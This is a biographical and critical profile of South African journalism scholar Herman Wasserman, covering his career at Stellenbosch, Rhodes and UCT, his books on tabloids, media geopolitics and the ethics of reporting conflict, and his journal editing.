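# Herman Wasserman: A Professional Biography of the South African Media Scholar

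## Education, journalism and university posts

Herman Wasserman (born 1969) is a South African media scholar and former newspaper journalist. He is Professor of Journalism at Stellenbosch University, east of Cape Town, where he directs the Centre for Information Integrity in Africa (CINIA), part of the Department of Journalism. He chaired the department from January 2023 until about the end of 2025. Earlier he taught at Newcastle and Sheffield in Britain, and at Rhodes University and the University of Cape Town (UCT) in South Africa. He writes mainly about journalism ethics, how African media report conflict and, in recent years, disinformation.

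Much of this work contrasts the Global South, meaning Africa, Latin America and much of Asia and the Middle East, with the richer countries of the Global North. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread deliberately, while misinformation is false content that people spread without intending to deceive. An invented cure for a disease may be disinformation when the person who made it up shares it and misinformation when a relative forwards it. Information integrity, the phrase in the name of his centre, means the accuracy, consistency and reliability of the information the public depends on.

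### A literary education and a newsroom

Wasserman started work as a journalist in 1995, a year after the first democratic election ended apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white minority rule. In an interview with Simon (2017), in *Understanding South African media through a global lens*, he called it "a period of redefinition for journalism", when reporters were working out their role in the new democracy. One approach, which South African media adopted from the West, was watchdog journalism, in which a journalist's main task is to expose wrongdoing by those in power. Wasserman considers that task very important in a country with a corruption problem, but he thinks it can also produce antagonistic journalism that is defined by its relation to the government and focuses mostly on questions of interest to an elite.

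Simon suggests that Wasserman's research career may have begun with that newsroom experience, which is a reasonable guess, though the route was indirect. By her account, he had been studying media ethics for about 15 years by 2017, so he began around 2002. Before then, he had mostly studied literature.

Wasserman earned all his degrees at Stellenbosch University, which listed them in *Herman Wasserman new chair of Journalism at SU* (2022): a BA in 1992, a BA Honours in 1993, an Honours in Journalism in 1995, an MA in 1997 and a DLitt (Doctor of Literature) in 2000. In South Africa an honours degree is a further year of study after a three-year bachelor's degree. According to the directory African Scientists, his first honours degree and his MA were in literature, and he passed both cum laude. He earned the DLitt with a research thesis, and the Stellenbosch library catalogues it as a PhD,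 though in Britain the title usually marks a higher or honorary doctorate.

Wasserman's (2000) thesis, *Postkoloniale kulturele identiteit in Afrikaanse kortverhale na 1994* (Postcolonial cultural identity in Afrikaans short stories after 1994), drew on postcolonial theory, which studies how writers answer the terms in which a colonial power described them and their world, a response critics call "writing back". Afrikaans is an awkward case for the theory because it was the language of Afrikaner nationalism, the movement that built apartheid. Wasserman treated Afrikaner nationalism and apartheid as the colonial discourse and asked how far short stories in the same language wrote back to it.

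Wasserman found characters and communities rebuilding their identity in two ways that the cultural theorist Stuart Hall had described. In some stories a colonised group claimed a fixed, shared identity for strategic reasons, while in others people kept renegotiating a mixed identity between cultures, in what the theorist Homi Bhabha calls a "Third Space". Disappointed with the country that had followed apartheid, some writers also used their stories to resist what they saw as new forms of cultural imperialism. Wasserman read the new stories as a continuation of several decades of dissent, and did not conclude that 1994 had transformed Afrikaans writing. A label that an earlier critic had applied to pre-1994 Afrikaans literature still fitted.

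The dates suggest that Wasserman did much of the work for his MA and doctorate while he was a reporter for Media24, a large South African publisher of newspapers and magazines. He worked in Cape Town, according to his old University of Sheffield staff page, which survives as a long quotation in SourceWatch's *Herman Wasserman*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about public relations and the media.

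### Stellenbosch, Britain and Rhodes

Wasserman taught in Stellenbosch's journalism department from 2002 to 2007. He began as Rykie van Reenen fellow, a post named after a well-known Afrikaans journalist, and rose to associate professor. During his years in Stellenbosch and Britain, he moved from studying literature to studying the media, but continued to work on identity. The books listed on his Sheffield page include *Shifting Selves*, a collection of essays on mass media, culture and identity after apartheid that he edited with Sean Jacobs.

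He then moved to Britain, where he taught at Newcastle for less than two years before joining Sheffield in September 2008 as a senior lecturer, a British rank below professor. Throughout this time he held a visiting title at Stellenbosch, Associate Professor Extraordinary, and continued to write a regular column on the media for a South African magazine.

Wasserman's return to South Africa, which came with a promotion to full professor, can be dated to around 2010. Sheffield still listed him on its staff page in March 2009. Ritimo's undated profile, *WASSERMAN Herman*, describes him as a professor in the journalism department at Rhodes University and only an honorary senior lecturer at Sheffield, and lists two books from 2010 as his recent publications.

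Wasserman became deputy head of the School of Journalism and Media Studies at Rhodes, in Grahamstown (now Makhanda) in the Eastern Cape. According to *Herman Wasserman*, a profile from about 2013 by FoME, a German forum on media and development, he co-directed a research programme at Rhodes on media and citizenship, funded by the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation in the United States. He was also part of two international projects on the media of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), one with Finnish funding and the other with Taiwanese. He still wrote occasional opinion pieces for the *Mail & Guardian*, *Daily Maverick* and *China Daily*.

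### Cape Town, 2015 to 2022

In 2015 Wasserman moved to UCT to run its Centre for Film and Media Studies (CFMS). The centre is an academic department, so UCT uses both "director" and "head of department" for him in its notices. While in the post, he also led the South African team in an international project on media, conflict and democratisation, with his CFMS colleagues Tanja Bosch and Wallace Chuma.

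When Wasserman left the University of Cape Town (UCT), his colleagues published a farewell, *CFMS Bids Farewell to Prof. Herman Wasserman* (2022), crediting him with raising the department's standing abroad. It mentions that he helped staff attend overseas conferences and helped set up a "twinned" master's degree in media studies with the Department of Media and Communications at the London School of Economics (LSE). The degree was still running in 2025, when Fumani Jwara, a staff member at Stellenbosch's centre for science communication, completed the joint MSc/MA in Global Media at UCT and LSE with a project on music as a way for marginalised communities to tell their stories.

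In their farewell, his colleagues also describe his work for the International Communication Association (ICA), a large association of communication scholars based in Washington. In 2022 he helped bring a conference hub to UCT so that local researchers could take part remotely in the ICA's annual meeting in Paris. His colleagues called him "instrumental" in launching the first ICA Africa conference, which UCT and Stellenbosch planned to host together in 2023. He did this work while at UCT, after his directorship had ended.

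ICA Africa was a regional meeting, separate from the association's main annual conference, which was first held in Africa in June 2026. Before that event, Wasserman, who chaired the local organising committee, told Sithole in *First ICA conference in Africa to tackle 'communication and inequalities in context'* that Cape Town had already hosted a smaller regional conference. The 2026 conference drew more than 3,000 delegates to the city, Roodt (2026) reported in *Department of Journalism leaves its mark on historic first African ICA Conference*. Wasserman argued there that knowledge "shaped primarily by scholars in well-resourced countries" gives only a partial understanding of the world. The 2022 hub was a modest attempt to address the same problem, since it spared local scholars the trip to France.

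Sources disagree about when he stopped running CFMS. His colleagues wrote in a late 2022 farewell that he was head "until 2019", while Stellenbosch, in announcing his appointment, gave the dates as 2015 to 2020. Articles from the time favour the later date. Bernardo (2020), in *Dual honours for UCT's Wasserman*, called him the centre's director on 3 June 2020, and the university did the same on 30 June in a press release, *UCT media professor to address first WHO infodemiology conference* (2020). By February 2021 the University of Cape Town (2021) was describing him only as a professor from the centre. Press offices do reuse old job titles, so the June articles are not proof, but they are better evidence than a farewell written two years later. He most likely stepped down in the second half of 2020 and stayed on as professor of media studies for about two more years.

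### Return to Stellenbosch

Stellenbosch announced on 4 July 2022 that Wasserman would become professor and chair of its Department of Journalism from January 2023, succeeding Lizette Rabe. The rector, Wim de Villiers, said that journalists now had to work in a world hostile to fair reporting, and that Wasserman was "ideally suited" to lead the department in these conditions. Anthony Leysens, the dean, valued his interdisciplinary research on culture, democracy, disinformation and power in the media of the Global South. Rabe wanted a leader of global standing at a time when the public needed help telling verified information from unverified information.

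When Stellenbosch University hired him, it counted 16 books, 86 peer-reviewed articles and 55 book chapters to his name, and noted that he had just led a large international study of false information in the Global South. It devoted one sentence to his years as a reporter. The university was hiring an internationally known researcher whose subject had become urgent, and who had also been its student and lecturer.

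Wasserman said on that occasion that journalism education should give students career skills and teach them to think critically about what the media do in politics and everyday life. He described journalism as in crisis over its authority, relevance, public trust and finances. He said educators had to imagine how it could "reconnect with audiences, collaborate with communities, reinvigorate democratic participation and foster critical citizenship", while political attacks on free expression were increasing and the spread of disinformation made independent reporting more necessary.

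This would require a journalism school to do much more than train reporters for existing newsrooms, and it fits his complaint about coverage that mostly serves an elite. It is harder to tell how far it changed the teaching. In Stellenbosch University's *JANUS* (2025), the department's alumni newsletter, the honours class of 2025 said it had looked for "stories and people that often go under the radar" for its annual publication. That is close to what Wasserman had called for, but another member of staff, Anneli Groenewald, guided the project, and plenty of journalism teachers would set students the same task. The ordinary professional training also continued, with a tour of financial newsrooms in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, and visits to media houses in Cape Town.

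CINIA, the research centre on false and harmful information, was the clearest addition of his term as chair. By March 2025 he was running both the centre and the department (Stellenbosch University, *Prof Wasserman discuss information integrity at Thought Leader Event 2025*, 2025).

### Visiting posts

Alongside these jobs, Wasserman has held several shorter appointments abroad. The Social Science Research Council's *Herman Wasserman* gives the fullest list, with visiting professorships at Munich, Indiana, Houston, Utrecht, Groningen and Tsinghua in Beijing. He was at Indiana early in his career, before he joined Sheffield, on a Fulbright fellowship (a United States government award for academic exchange) at the university's School of Journalism. The University of Missouri twice elected him a fellow of its colloquia on media ethics.

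Munich has been the most lasting of these connections. In 2017 he was planning to spend a sabbatical the following year at the city's Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, on a German research award. He told Simon that South African media research tended to be "quite parochial" and that the award would let him study African media in a wider setting. In 2024 and 2025 he was a visiting fellow at the university's Center for Advanced Studies LMU, in a research group on messaging apps, encryption and extreme speech. The anthropologist Sahana Udupa had invited him, and they co-edited a book on WhatsApp.

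### His present position

Wasserman no longer chairs the Department of Journalism. He was still chair late in 2025, when he signed the opening letter of that year's *Janus* as "Department Chair" as the honours students approached their final assessments. On 26 January 2026, Marenet Jordaan welcomed the next honours class as chair, according to Stellenbosch University's *Brand new faces at the Department of Journalism* (2026). The handover therefore took place in the last months of 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, after Wasserman had been chair for about three years. Jordaan is a senior lecturer who studies journalists' working roles and was a journalism student in the department in 2001.

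In July 2026, Stellenbosch University's *Staff* page for the department listed Jordaan as chair and Wasserman as Professor of Journalism and director of CINIA. The university had used the same titles in May in *Press Freedom celebration calls for moment of reflection* (2026), and Roodt used them in June.

Many profiles elsewhere are out of date. In the summer of 2026, the Social Science Research Council's profile and Daily Maverick's *Herman Wasserman* author page still listed him as chair. The Council's profile also listed his book *Media on the Margins* as forthcoming, although he had launched it at the ICA conference that June, which suggests that nobody had updated the profile for some time.

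## Main books and their arguments

Since his doctoral thesis, Wasserman has written three monographs, on tabloid newspapers, South Africa's place in the world's media, and the reporting of conflict in Africa. In all three he asks whom journalism serves in a young and very unequal democracy.

### Tabloid Journalism in South Africa (2010)

In the early 2000s, South African media companies launched tabloids for poor and working-class black readers. When Wasserman wrote *Tabloid Journalism in South Africa*, the largest of these, the *Daily Sun*, sold about 500,000 copies a day, while its nearest daily rival, *The Star*, sold about 178,000. Because readers shared copies, the *Daily Sun* had about 4.7 million regular readers. It printed sex, rumour and stories of the supernatural, and critics accused it of sexism, xenophobia and stretching the truth. Wasserman wanted to know why millions of people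 considered its content a "true story" when others dismissed it as trash.

Rhodes University's *Citation for the Vice-Chancellor's Book Award* (2012) describes his book as the first book-length study of these papers. He interviewed editors and journalists, ran focus groups with readers and watched reporters work in their newsrooms. He used articles as illustrations and did not attempt a systematic count of the papers' content or a long ethnography of their readers.

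Wasserman begins his explanation of the tabloids with the loss of the small opposition papers, which under apartheid had carried opinions that the commercial press left out. Nearly all of them disappeared after democracy came in 1994, and the commercial papers made their money by selling advertisers access to well-off readers. Even the *Sowetan* and *City Press*, which had black readers, aimed at the middle class. Large media companies saw a market in everyone else, including younger workers who might soon have money to spend. Wasserman treats any public benefit from the tabloids as a by-product of the search for profit, and the papers themselves as no more than a substitute for real community or alternative papers.

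Wasserman's treatment of truth shows most clearly what the tabloids offered their readers. The *Daily Sun*'s publisher, Deon du Plessis, described its core reader as the "man in the blue overalls", and a mannequin of this man reading the paper stood at the entrance to its Johannesburg offices. One of the book's epigraphs quotes a real reader, who gives the headline "Mum tries to cook baby!" as an example of a true story. Wasserman argues that readers who called such stories true meant more than that the incident had happened. They also meant that the paper described, in their own idiom, a precarious and dangerous life they recognised, at a time when many of them had lost faith in statistics, politicians and experts. He concluded from their responses that the tabloids gave them daily company, a part of the media they could trust and feel was theirs, and some confirmation that they counted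 as citizens. In an article for *The Media Online*, Wasserman (2009) added that tabloid editors valued investigation and time in the field, while "cut and paste" desk work had become common in the mainstream press.

This idea of truth is lenient, because a story can seem true to people who live with crime and poverty and still be false. A false story may harm the people it names.

Established journalists disapproved of the tabloids. The South African National Editors' Forum considered barring tabloid journalists. *Tackles and sidesteps* describes a weekly *Sunday Times* column, "Tabloid Week", that often ridiculed the papers' stories. Wasserman calls this reaction "paradigm repair", in which members of a profession reassert its rules by disowning someone who breaks them. By condemning the tabloids, mainstream journalists could reaffirm objectivity and balance without asking why they had so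 few poor readers. In his inaugural lecture at Rhodes, *Journalism in a New Democracy*, he also cited the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people express class divisions through judgements of taste.

Academic journals received the book well. The bookseller World of Books quotes *Choice*, an American review journal for libraries, as highly recommending it. Wasserman expected some readers to call the book a hagiography. He replied in his opening chapter that he was arguing against a predictable and often elitist debate, and that he criticised the tabloids too. He also conceded that he studied them as an outsider, a member of the historically privileged class who had spent periods abroad. He chose not to dwell on the tabloids' ethical lapses. Xenophobia is the charge against them that matters most to his case, because a paper can make one group of poor people feel included at the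 expense of another. In the Rhodes lecture he granted that publishers might be exploiting inclusion for profit, but maintained that the tabloids had still included citizens whom the respectable press had left out.

The *Daily Sun* later lost readers. In *Making media matter*, Wasserman (2024) put its circulation at under 12,000 and reported that its owner, Media24, planned to close the print edition. He joked that his book had probably "attained dinosaur status" too. In 2010 he had used the tabloids as evidence that print would not necessarily decline everywhere as it had in the Global North, but it later declined in South Africa too. His account of whom the other papers ignored holds up better. He noted that when Media24 announced the closures, the public outcry was mostly about its Afrikaans newspapers.

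### Media, Geopolitics, and Power (2018)

Wasserman's study of tabloids had given him reason to distrust scholars who treat Europe and North America as forerunners of media trends everywhere. *Media, Geopolitics, and Power* extends that argument to all South African media. He asks how the media's changes after apartheid fit into wider shifts in global power, rather than treating the country as an isolated case. According to Garman (2019), in *Book Review*, most of the material comes from his own earlier research and the international studies he had joined.

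Wasserman begins by rejecting the idea that the media simply moved from repression to freedom. Black investors acquired more of the press and newsrooms became more representative, but newspapers kept competing for the same affluent readers. He describes this with two terms from the media scholar Colin Sparks, "elite continuity" and "elite renewal", meaning that new people join the elite and the media continue to serve it. According to Garman, this leads Wasserman to argue that organisations that defend press freedom, such as the editors' forum and the campaign group Right2Know, focused on laws and regulators and almost entirely ignored the economics of the media.

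Wasserman then turns to professional values such as independence, objectivity and the watchdog role. Journalists often treat these as universal, but he traces them to particular Western traditions. He is also dissatisfied with "Afriethics", an African alternative that gives more weight to national unity and the community. Critics say it treats African culture as a fixed essence. He recommends studying how people in a given place interpret and apply an ethical idea before deciding whether it suits them.

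China is his main example of how this works across borders. A reviewer of the book, in Daily Maverick's *Untangling the role of journalism when the model is broken*, admitted to not seeing China's relevance. Wasserman uses the chapter to test whether media in the Global South merely absorb what powerful countries send them. Chinese companies had invested in South African media, and China was using media across Africa to build "soft power", or influence through attraction instead of force. Wasserman led a project on the subject, funded by South Africa's state-run National Research Foundation. In the book, he drew on the opinions of people in and around professional journalism and concluded that Chinese media had so far had little effect on South Africans' values, reporting practices or news. After apartheid, South Africans were suspicious of anything that looked like propaganda.

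Opinions are limited evidence here because journalists may not notice an influence on their own work, and an owner can affect what a newspaper leaves out without changing anyone's values.

Wasserman was also interested in the Chinese approach, sometimes called "constructive journalism", as a contrast to Western journalism. He told Simon that its arrival had forced reflection on the values behind African journalists' work, but added, "This is not to say the Chinese model is preferable." He wanted African journalists to ask how they had acquired their present norms and what would suit their societies best.

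Garman praises the book almost without reservation, but she has professional ties to Wasserman, having worked with him at Rhodes and edited a book with him in 2017. A reviewer for the South African website The Journalist asked for more on how ordinary Africans use mobile phones and for comparisons with other countries in the Global South. The same reviewer found a tension in the main argument. Wasserman objects to scholars who take their theory from the West and only their evidence from elsewhere. Yet he recommends studying the Global South because it often feels global changes first, and suggests that anyone curious about how climate change will affect the North should speak to African farmers. The reviewer pointed out that the South is still supplying the evidence in that example.

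The objection is fair. Wasserman replies in the book that scholars in the South should have equal status in producing knowledge, but this is more a demand than a method. He answers the objection better in his next monograph, where he develops a general theory of journalism ethics from African conflicts, although several of the thinkers he relies on are European or American.

### The Ethics of Engagement (2020)

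Oxford University Press released the e-book of *The Ethics of Engagement* on 23 November 2020 and the hardback on 3 March 2021, so Wasserman's profiles date the book to 2020 while a library catalogue dates it to 2021. Some profiles give only the subtitle, *Media, Conflict and Democracy in Africa*, which makes it look like a different book.

Wasserman asks how journalists should report the conflicts that accompany a transition to democracy in a very unequal society. New Books Network's *Herman Wasserman, "The Ethics of Engagement"* lists student protests, community activism, struggles over resources and quarrels on social media among his cases. He starts from agonism, a school of political theory in which conflict is a normal part of democracy. Agonists think that nobody can abolish conflict, but that opponents can learn to treat each other as adversaries to argue with rather than enemies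 to destroy. Journalists influence how a conflict develops by choosing what to cover and whom to quote, and Wasserman finds that they favour elites and give marginal groups only superficial attention.

He does not expect professional codes to correct this. In the Rhodes lecture, where he had set out much of the theory, he used a distinction that the economist Amartya Sen takes from early Indian jurisprudence. *Niti* is justice as correct rules and procedures, and *nyaya* is justice as people experience it in their lives. A newspaper can satisfy *niti* by following the press code and still leave most citizens unheard.

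Wasserman's remedy is listening, which means seeking out and hearing people whom the media have ignored or stereotyped. He distinguishes it from "giving voice to the voiceless", because reporters who try to do that often let people speak only in a role, such as the poor or the striking miner. He wants journalists to accept that they may be complicit in the problem, find the places where people are already speaking for themselves, and let those people help set the agenda. He also borrows the idea of a "proper distance" from the media scholar Roger Silverstone. A reporter embedded with the army is too close to its soldiers to stay vigilant, and one who can only pity a victim is too far away to understand.

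One of the book's examples is *The Herald*, an Eastern Cape newspaper. In 2011 its editor, Heather Robertson, began community dialogues with Allan Zinn of Nelson Mandela University. Journalists regularly met residents to hear their concerns and what they wanted the paper to cover. Glenda Daniels, a media scholar at Wits University in Johannesburg, reviewed the book for Daily Maverick and called the dialogues a successful intervention, but asked what happens when such an editor leaves. She wrote that most dialogues of this kind had become sources of revenue, as sponsored webinars or expensive events where elites talk to each other. She liked the idea of opening up journalism but doubted that newsrooms losing staff could do it.

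Wasserman gave a partial answer in the Rhodes lecture by quoting the photojournalist Greg Marinovich. When asked whether better reporting needed more resources, Marinovich replied that it was about looking at what people were telling you. That may be true of one experienced reporter on one big story, but it does not explain how an editor could pay for reporters to listen every week.

### Evidence from four countries

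Wasserman's diagnosis has firmer support than his remedy. Much of that support comes from the Media, Conflict and Democratisation project, whose South African team he led. The researchers compared Egypt, Kenya, Serbia and South Africa, which had taken very different routes out of authoritarian rule. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, they combined content analysis with interviews and a large-scale study of Twitter. For the content analysis, reported in *Media framing of democratisation conflicts in Egypt, Kenya, Serbia and South Africa*, Vladisavljević and Voltmer (2017) used 5,162 newspaper articles and news stories about conflicts over citizenship, elections, the distribution of power and transitional justice (how a new government deals with the crimes of the old one). They chose outlets for their relevance and their degree of independence from governments and parties.

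The project team found that democratisation gave previously silenced people room to speak, but also set off and intensified conflicts between competing values. Wasserman, Bosch and Chuma (2016) reported in *Voices of the poor are missing from South Africa's media* that journalists in all four countries often reduced disputes about citizenship to legal questions about rights and paid less attention to culture.

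In South Africa the team studied "service delivery protests", in which residents demonstrate against poor public services such as water, housing and electricity. *Print media coverage of service delivery protests in South Africa* (Wasserman, Chuma and Bosch, 2018) treated these protests as a form of communication and analysed how newspapers covered them. Wasserman told Simon that journalists routinely reported them only as an inconvenience to the middle classes, often as part of the traffic report. They rarely asked protesters why they were protesting or why they had given up on other ways of being heard. Poor communities told the researchers that the media did not take their problems seriously. The three scholars blamed the way newsrooms set their agendas rather than deliberate distortion by reporters.

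These findings show that a problem exists and is not the fault of a few careless reporters. They do not show that a newspaper that listened would make protests less violent or local government more responsive. To test that, researchers would need to compare places before and after a newspaper changed its methods, or places with and without something like the *Herald* dialogues.

### Listening and the watchdog role

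Wasserman finds watchdog journalism too narrow as well as too antagonistic. He argued at Rhodes that reporters direct it at the government more than at big business, and that at worst the press resists any criticism of itself. Yet investigative reporting has served South Africa well, as the *Daily Maverick* reviewer of his 2018 book pointed out, citing the stories about Nkandla, President Jacob Zuma's private home, and the Guptas, a business family at the centre of a vast corruption scandal. The reviewer asked where the country would be without the "bulldog" approach of investigative journalists.

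Wasserman answers that listening is a way of confronting power, because journalists can hear what citizens are telling each other and take it to those who govern them. His best example is Marikana, where police shot dead 34 striking miners in August 2012. The first footage came from cameras behind the police line, and most reporters neglected to speak to the miners. They missed the most important accusation against the police, that another group of officers, out of the cameras' sight, had fired most of the shots. Fieldwork at the site by the sociologist Peter Alexander and his colleagues suggested this had happened, but journalists ignored or scoffed at the findings until Marinovich investigated for *Daily Maverick* and largely confirmed them.

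The case is convincing, but not every investigation begins this way. The Gupta Leaks reports depended on leaked emails, which a community meeting would not have produced. Wasserman does not propose giving up such work. He told Simon that he wanted to add care and social justice to journalism in a way that strengthened its ability to hold state, corporate and social power to account, and Daniels also read him as leaving room for watchdog reporting. The two kinds of journalism compete mainly for time and staff, which most newsrooms lack.

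A greater problem for his position is that governments can easily abuse a duty to calm conflict. Wasserman acknowledges this in *Ethics, media literacy and audience engagement in Africa*, where he writes that Rwanda's government outlawed references to ethnicity, ostensibly to prevent conflict, and that the ban led to the closure of several newspapers and the imprisonment of journalists. He also argues that codes which journalists enforce themselves can help them resist government interference, a more positive view of professional codes than he usually takes.

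The same article includes a case that supports his argument. The *Sunday Times* had to apologise for publishing false stories. Factions in the ruling party had planted them to undermine the revenue service and other state institutions, and the reporters who trusted these sources thought they were exposing wrongdoing.

### Edited books and the 2024 lecture

Wasserman has edited more books than he has written alone. *Professor Herman Wasserman*, a profile by the Centre for Freedom of the Media in Sheffield, lists *Media Ethics Beyond Borders* (2010, with Stephen Ward), *Press Freedom in Africa* (2013) and *Media Ethics and Justice in a Global Age* (2015, with Shakuntala Rao). He also edited *Reporting China in Africa* (2014) and, with Xiaoling Zhang and Winston Mano, *Chinese Media and Soft Power in Africa* (2016). His later collections are about disinformation and WhatsApp. By July 2024 he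 had published 17 books, 94 peer-reviewed articles and 56 book chapters.

He gave his inaugural lecture at Stellenbosch, "Making Media Matter: On Truth, Dignity and Love", on 23 July 2024, a year and a half after he took up the chair. As at Rhodes, he built on the work of the ethicists Clifford Christians and Kaarle Nordenstreng, who derive three principles from the sacredness of human life: telling the truth, respecting human dignity and doing no harm. His own additions were mostly about truth and harm.

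Wasserman argued that fact-checkers will have limited success against disinformation, because people believe it out of anxieties and political loyalties that corrections do not address. He made his earlier defence of the tabloids part of an argument about trust, saying that audiences also need stories that connect with their lives and naming the *Daily Sun*, community radio and soap operas among the media that had provided them.

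He found "do no harm" too passive and replaced it with love, by which he meant a firm commitment to fairness and to other people's interests. Love in this sense requires neither agreement nor sentiment, but it rules out neutrality in the face of injustice. He called the claim that the media only hold up a mirror to society "a moral cop-out". As a practical example of dignity, he gave his department's new module in narrative journalism, in which students reflect on their own background before they interview people from other communities. The module partly answers Daniels's question about how to put listening into practice, at least for future reporters.

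Wasserman had also become gloomier. Garman was struck that he did not accept the usual talk of a "crisis" in journalism in his 2018 book. By 2022 he was using the word, and in the 2024 lecture he took up a call by the media scholars Barbie Zelizer, Pablo Boczkowski and Chris Anderson for revolution in journalism instead of reform. Under this proposal, journalists would stop trying to restore their old authority, accept a less central place and rebuild their relationship with the public. He told the audience that South African media companies blamed Google and Meta for taking most of the advertising money, and considered this a bigger threat to press freedom than the government. He did not propose a way to replace that money.

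## Journal editing and honours

Wasserman criticises academic publishing much as he criticises newspapers. In his view, scholars in rich countries write the theories, and journals publish scholars from elsewhere mainly for their examples. He has had some power to change this as an editor, first at *African Journalism Studies* and then at two journals of the International Communication Association (ICA).

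### African Journalism Studies

Arnold de Beer, one of the first scholars of journalism in South Africa, founded the journal in 1980 as *Ecquid Novi*, Latin for "anything new?". He had already helped set up SACOMM, the country's association of communication scholars. According to SACOMM's obituary, *Prof Arnold S. (Arrie) de Beer*, he attended the 1974 meeting on forming such a body and helped draft its first constitution in 1977. Scholars abroad were boycotting South African universities over apartheid for much of this period. De Beer's journal gave local researchers a place to publish and argue, and tried to build links with colleagues overseas. Until about 2003 it dealt mostly with the press in South Africa and the West.

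*Paradigm Shift in the Work of Arnold de Beer and Ecquid Novi* (2021) describes fundamental disputes between communication science and media studies, and between researchers who trusted in objectivity and those who did not. Its author, who had known de Beer for 45 years, tells the story as a medieval joust.

The journal became *Ecquid Novi: African Journalism Studies* when it relaunched in 2007, and had dropped "Ecquid Novi" from its title by 2015. In 2008 it joined the Social Sciences Citation Index, a database many universities consult when judging where their staff publish. In 2011 it moved from a university press in Wisconsin to the commercial publisher Routledge, part of Taylor & Francis, in association with the University of South Africa's press.

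Wasserman probably succeeded de Beer around the time of the relaunch. He wrote a short essay for the first issue of 2007, and he was editor-in-chief by 2009, when he wrote the thirtieth-anniversary editorial in that role. Ritimo also describes him as the editor in its profile from his early years at Rhodes.

Under Wasserman the journal published more research from the rest of the continent, a change that had begun before he took over. One issue in 2012 was billed as journalism "from all four corners" of Africa. The next carried six essays translated from French, which its guest editor, Marie-Soleil Frère, hoped would get researchers in French-speaking and English-speaking Africa to read each other's work. The journal also covered Chinese involvement in African media and sought comparisons with India and Latin America. Most articles still came from former British colonies, however, and North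 Africa received little attention.

African Journalism Studies now has few direct rivals. In an endorsement the journal chose for its front page, the media scholar Keyan Tomaselli calls it "the premier journalism studies journal in and on Africa". The editors define journalism broadly enough to include documentary film, narrative non-fiction and social media. South Africa's higher education department accredits the journal for university research purposes.

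Wasserman almost certainly no longer edits the journal, although he is still listed as editor-in-chief in his Social Science Research Council profile and on his Daily Maverick author page. He still held the position when he interviewed his predecessor for the journal's second issue of 2021, according to the abstract of *What is the News About Journalism?* (Wasserman, 2021). In November 2022 his University of Cape Town colleagues wrote that he had given it up in 2021, but Stellenbosch University had called him editor-in-chief only four months before they wrote this.

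The journal's front page does not name an editor. An undated author page, European Journalism Observatory's *Beth Pearson and Hayes Mawindi Mabweazara*, identifies Mabweazara, a senior lecturer at Glasgow, as the editor. He had been associate editor since 2015, according to University of Glasgow's *Welcome new lecturer, Hayes Mabweazara*, which would have made him an obvious successor. The two profiles that still list Wasserman as editor also list him as chair of his department, so they are weak evidence. The year Wasserman left is less certain, because the farewell that gives it as 2021 probably misdates the end of his directorship at Cape Town.

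### The Annals and the Journal of Communication

In August 2020 Wasserman took over as editor of the *Annals of the International Communication Association*, a quarterly that grew out of the *Communication Yearbook* series. He had been an associate editor there for a few years. He succeeded David Ewoldsen of Michigan State University and promised to continue Ewoldsen's efforts to bring in a wider range of authors. Bernardo reported that Wasserman was also editing *African Journalism Studies* at the time, serving as associate editor of two other journals and sitting on the boards of 12 more.

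The *Annals of the International Communication Association* publishes reviews of existing research, theoretical essays and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Its *About this journal* page, from Wasserman's time as editor, says it does not accept empirical studies of a single country or case. That rule suits his complaint, since it requires authors from both Nairobi and New York to write about more than a local example. But it also excludes the research that poorly funded departments can most easily do.

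The same page lists his four associate editors, three of whom worked in Chile, Kenya and Singapore and the fourth in Munich. The wider board was more conventional, with 14 of its 37 members working in the United States and five at African universities. Authors who wanted their articles to be free to read might have to pay, unless their university or funder had an agreement with the publisher. Other articles required a subscription, which limits what a diverse board can do for readers at poorer universities.

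His term appears to have ended in December 2025. In September 2024, the International Communication Association's *Call for Editorial Nominations* (2024) advertised a four-year term editing the *Annals* from January 2026, with the transition starting the previous autumn. His successor may be Cherian George, a media scholar who sat on Wasserman's board. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Annals of the International Communication Association (Journal)* lists a "C. George" as editor, but the entry is undated and falls under a heading that also covers reviewers.

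In 2026 the International Communication Association announced in its *Call for Nominations* that Wasserman would be one of five incoming editors-in-chief of its flagship journal, the *Journal of Communication*, for a four-year term starting that September. The journal was first published in 1951. He already knew at least two of the other editors from the *Annals*, where Weiyu Zhang of the National University of Singapore had been one of his associate editors and Dani Madrid-Morales of Sheffield had sat on the board. The remaining two, Julia Sonnevend and Sung-Un Yang, work in the United States.

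Their plans are broader and less combative than Wasserman's earlier programme. The five want to publish good work from every part of the discipline, whatever its method or theory. The University of Sheffield's *Dr Dani Madrid-Morales appointed Co-Editor-in-Chief of prestigious Journal of Communication* lists their priorities, which include "globally inclusive" scholarship and research on trust, authenticity and AI. They also intend to let associate editors choose reviewers and decide on manuscripts, so that some can later become editors. This could do more for the field's diversity than another special issue, provided the associate editors come from enough places.

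### Decolonizing communication studies

While he was still an associate editor of the *Annals*, Wasserman worked on a special issue titled "Decolonizing Communication Studies: A View from the Global South". He invited researchers based in the Global South to assess whole established fields within the discipline, such as intercultural communication, environmental communication and feminist scholarship. Senior scholars at well-known universities in the Global North usually write such assessments.

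Communication scholars had been trying to "de-westernise" their discipline for more than a decade. Wasserman told Bernardo that scholars had to go beyond including diverse perspectives and do "the difficult, critical work of engaging the foundational theories, concepts and assumptions" of the field. He reasoned that social scientists build theories by generalising from experience. If most of that experience comes from a few rich countries, the result is a local theory that everyone treats as universal, and research from other places counts as an application of the theory or an exception to it.

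In Wasserman's own field, for example, someone might assume that a free commercial press will speak for the public, and invite a South African scholar to test the idea on Johannesburg's newspapers. The journal gains an African author, but the study starts from an assumption that never fitted South Africa, where commercial papers wrote mainly for a well-off minority. Under Wasserman's programme, the scholar would be free to question that assumption, and editors would treat the answer as relevant to London's newspapers too.

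There is a serious case that this gets the priorities wrong. Scholars of African journalism have argued about Western dominance for decades but have produced few influential theories of their own. The best known are Afriethics and approaches based on *ubuntu*, a southern African idea that people become fully human through other people. Critics have accused both of essentialism.

Much African research is hard to find outside the continent, and many African universities cannot afford the main journals or send staff to the big conferences. A scholar with limited time might therefore do more good by doing a solid study and getting people to read it than by joining another debate about decolonization. A search for distinctly African ideas may even please Northern editors who expect Africa to be different, and so keep African scholars in their old role.

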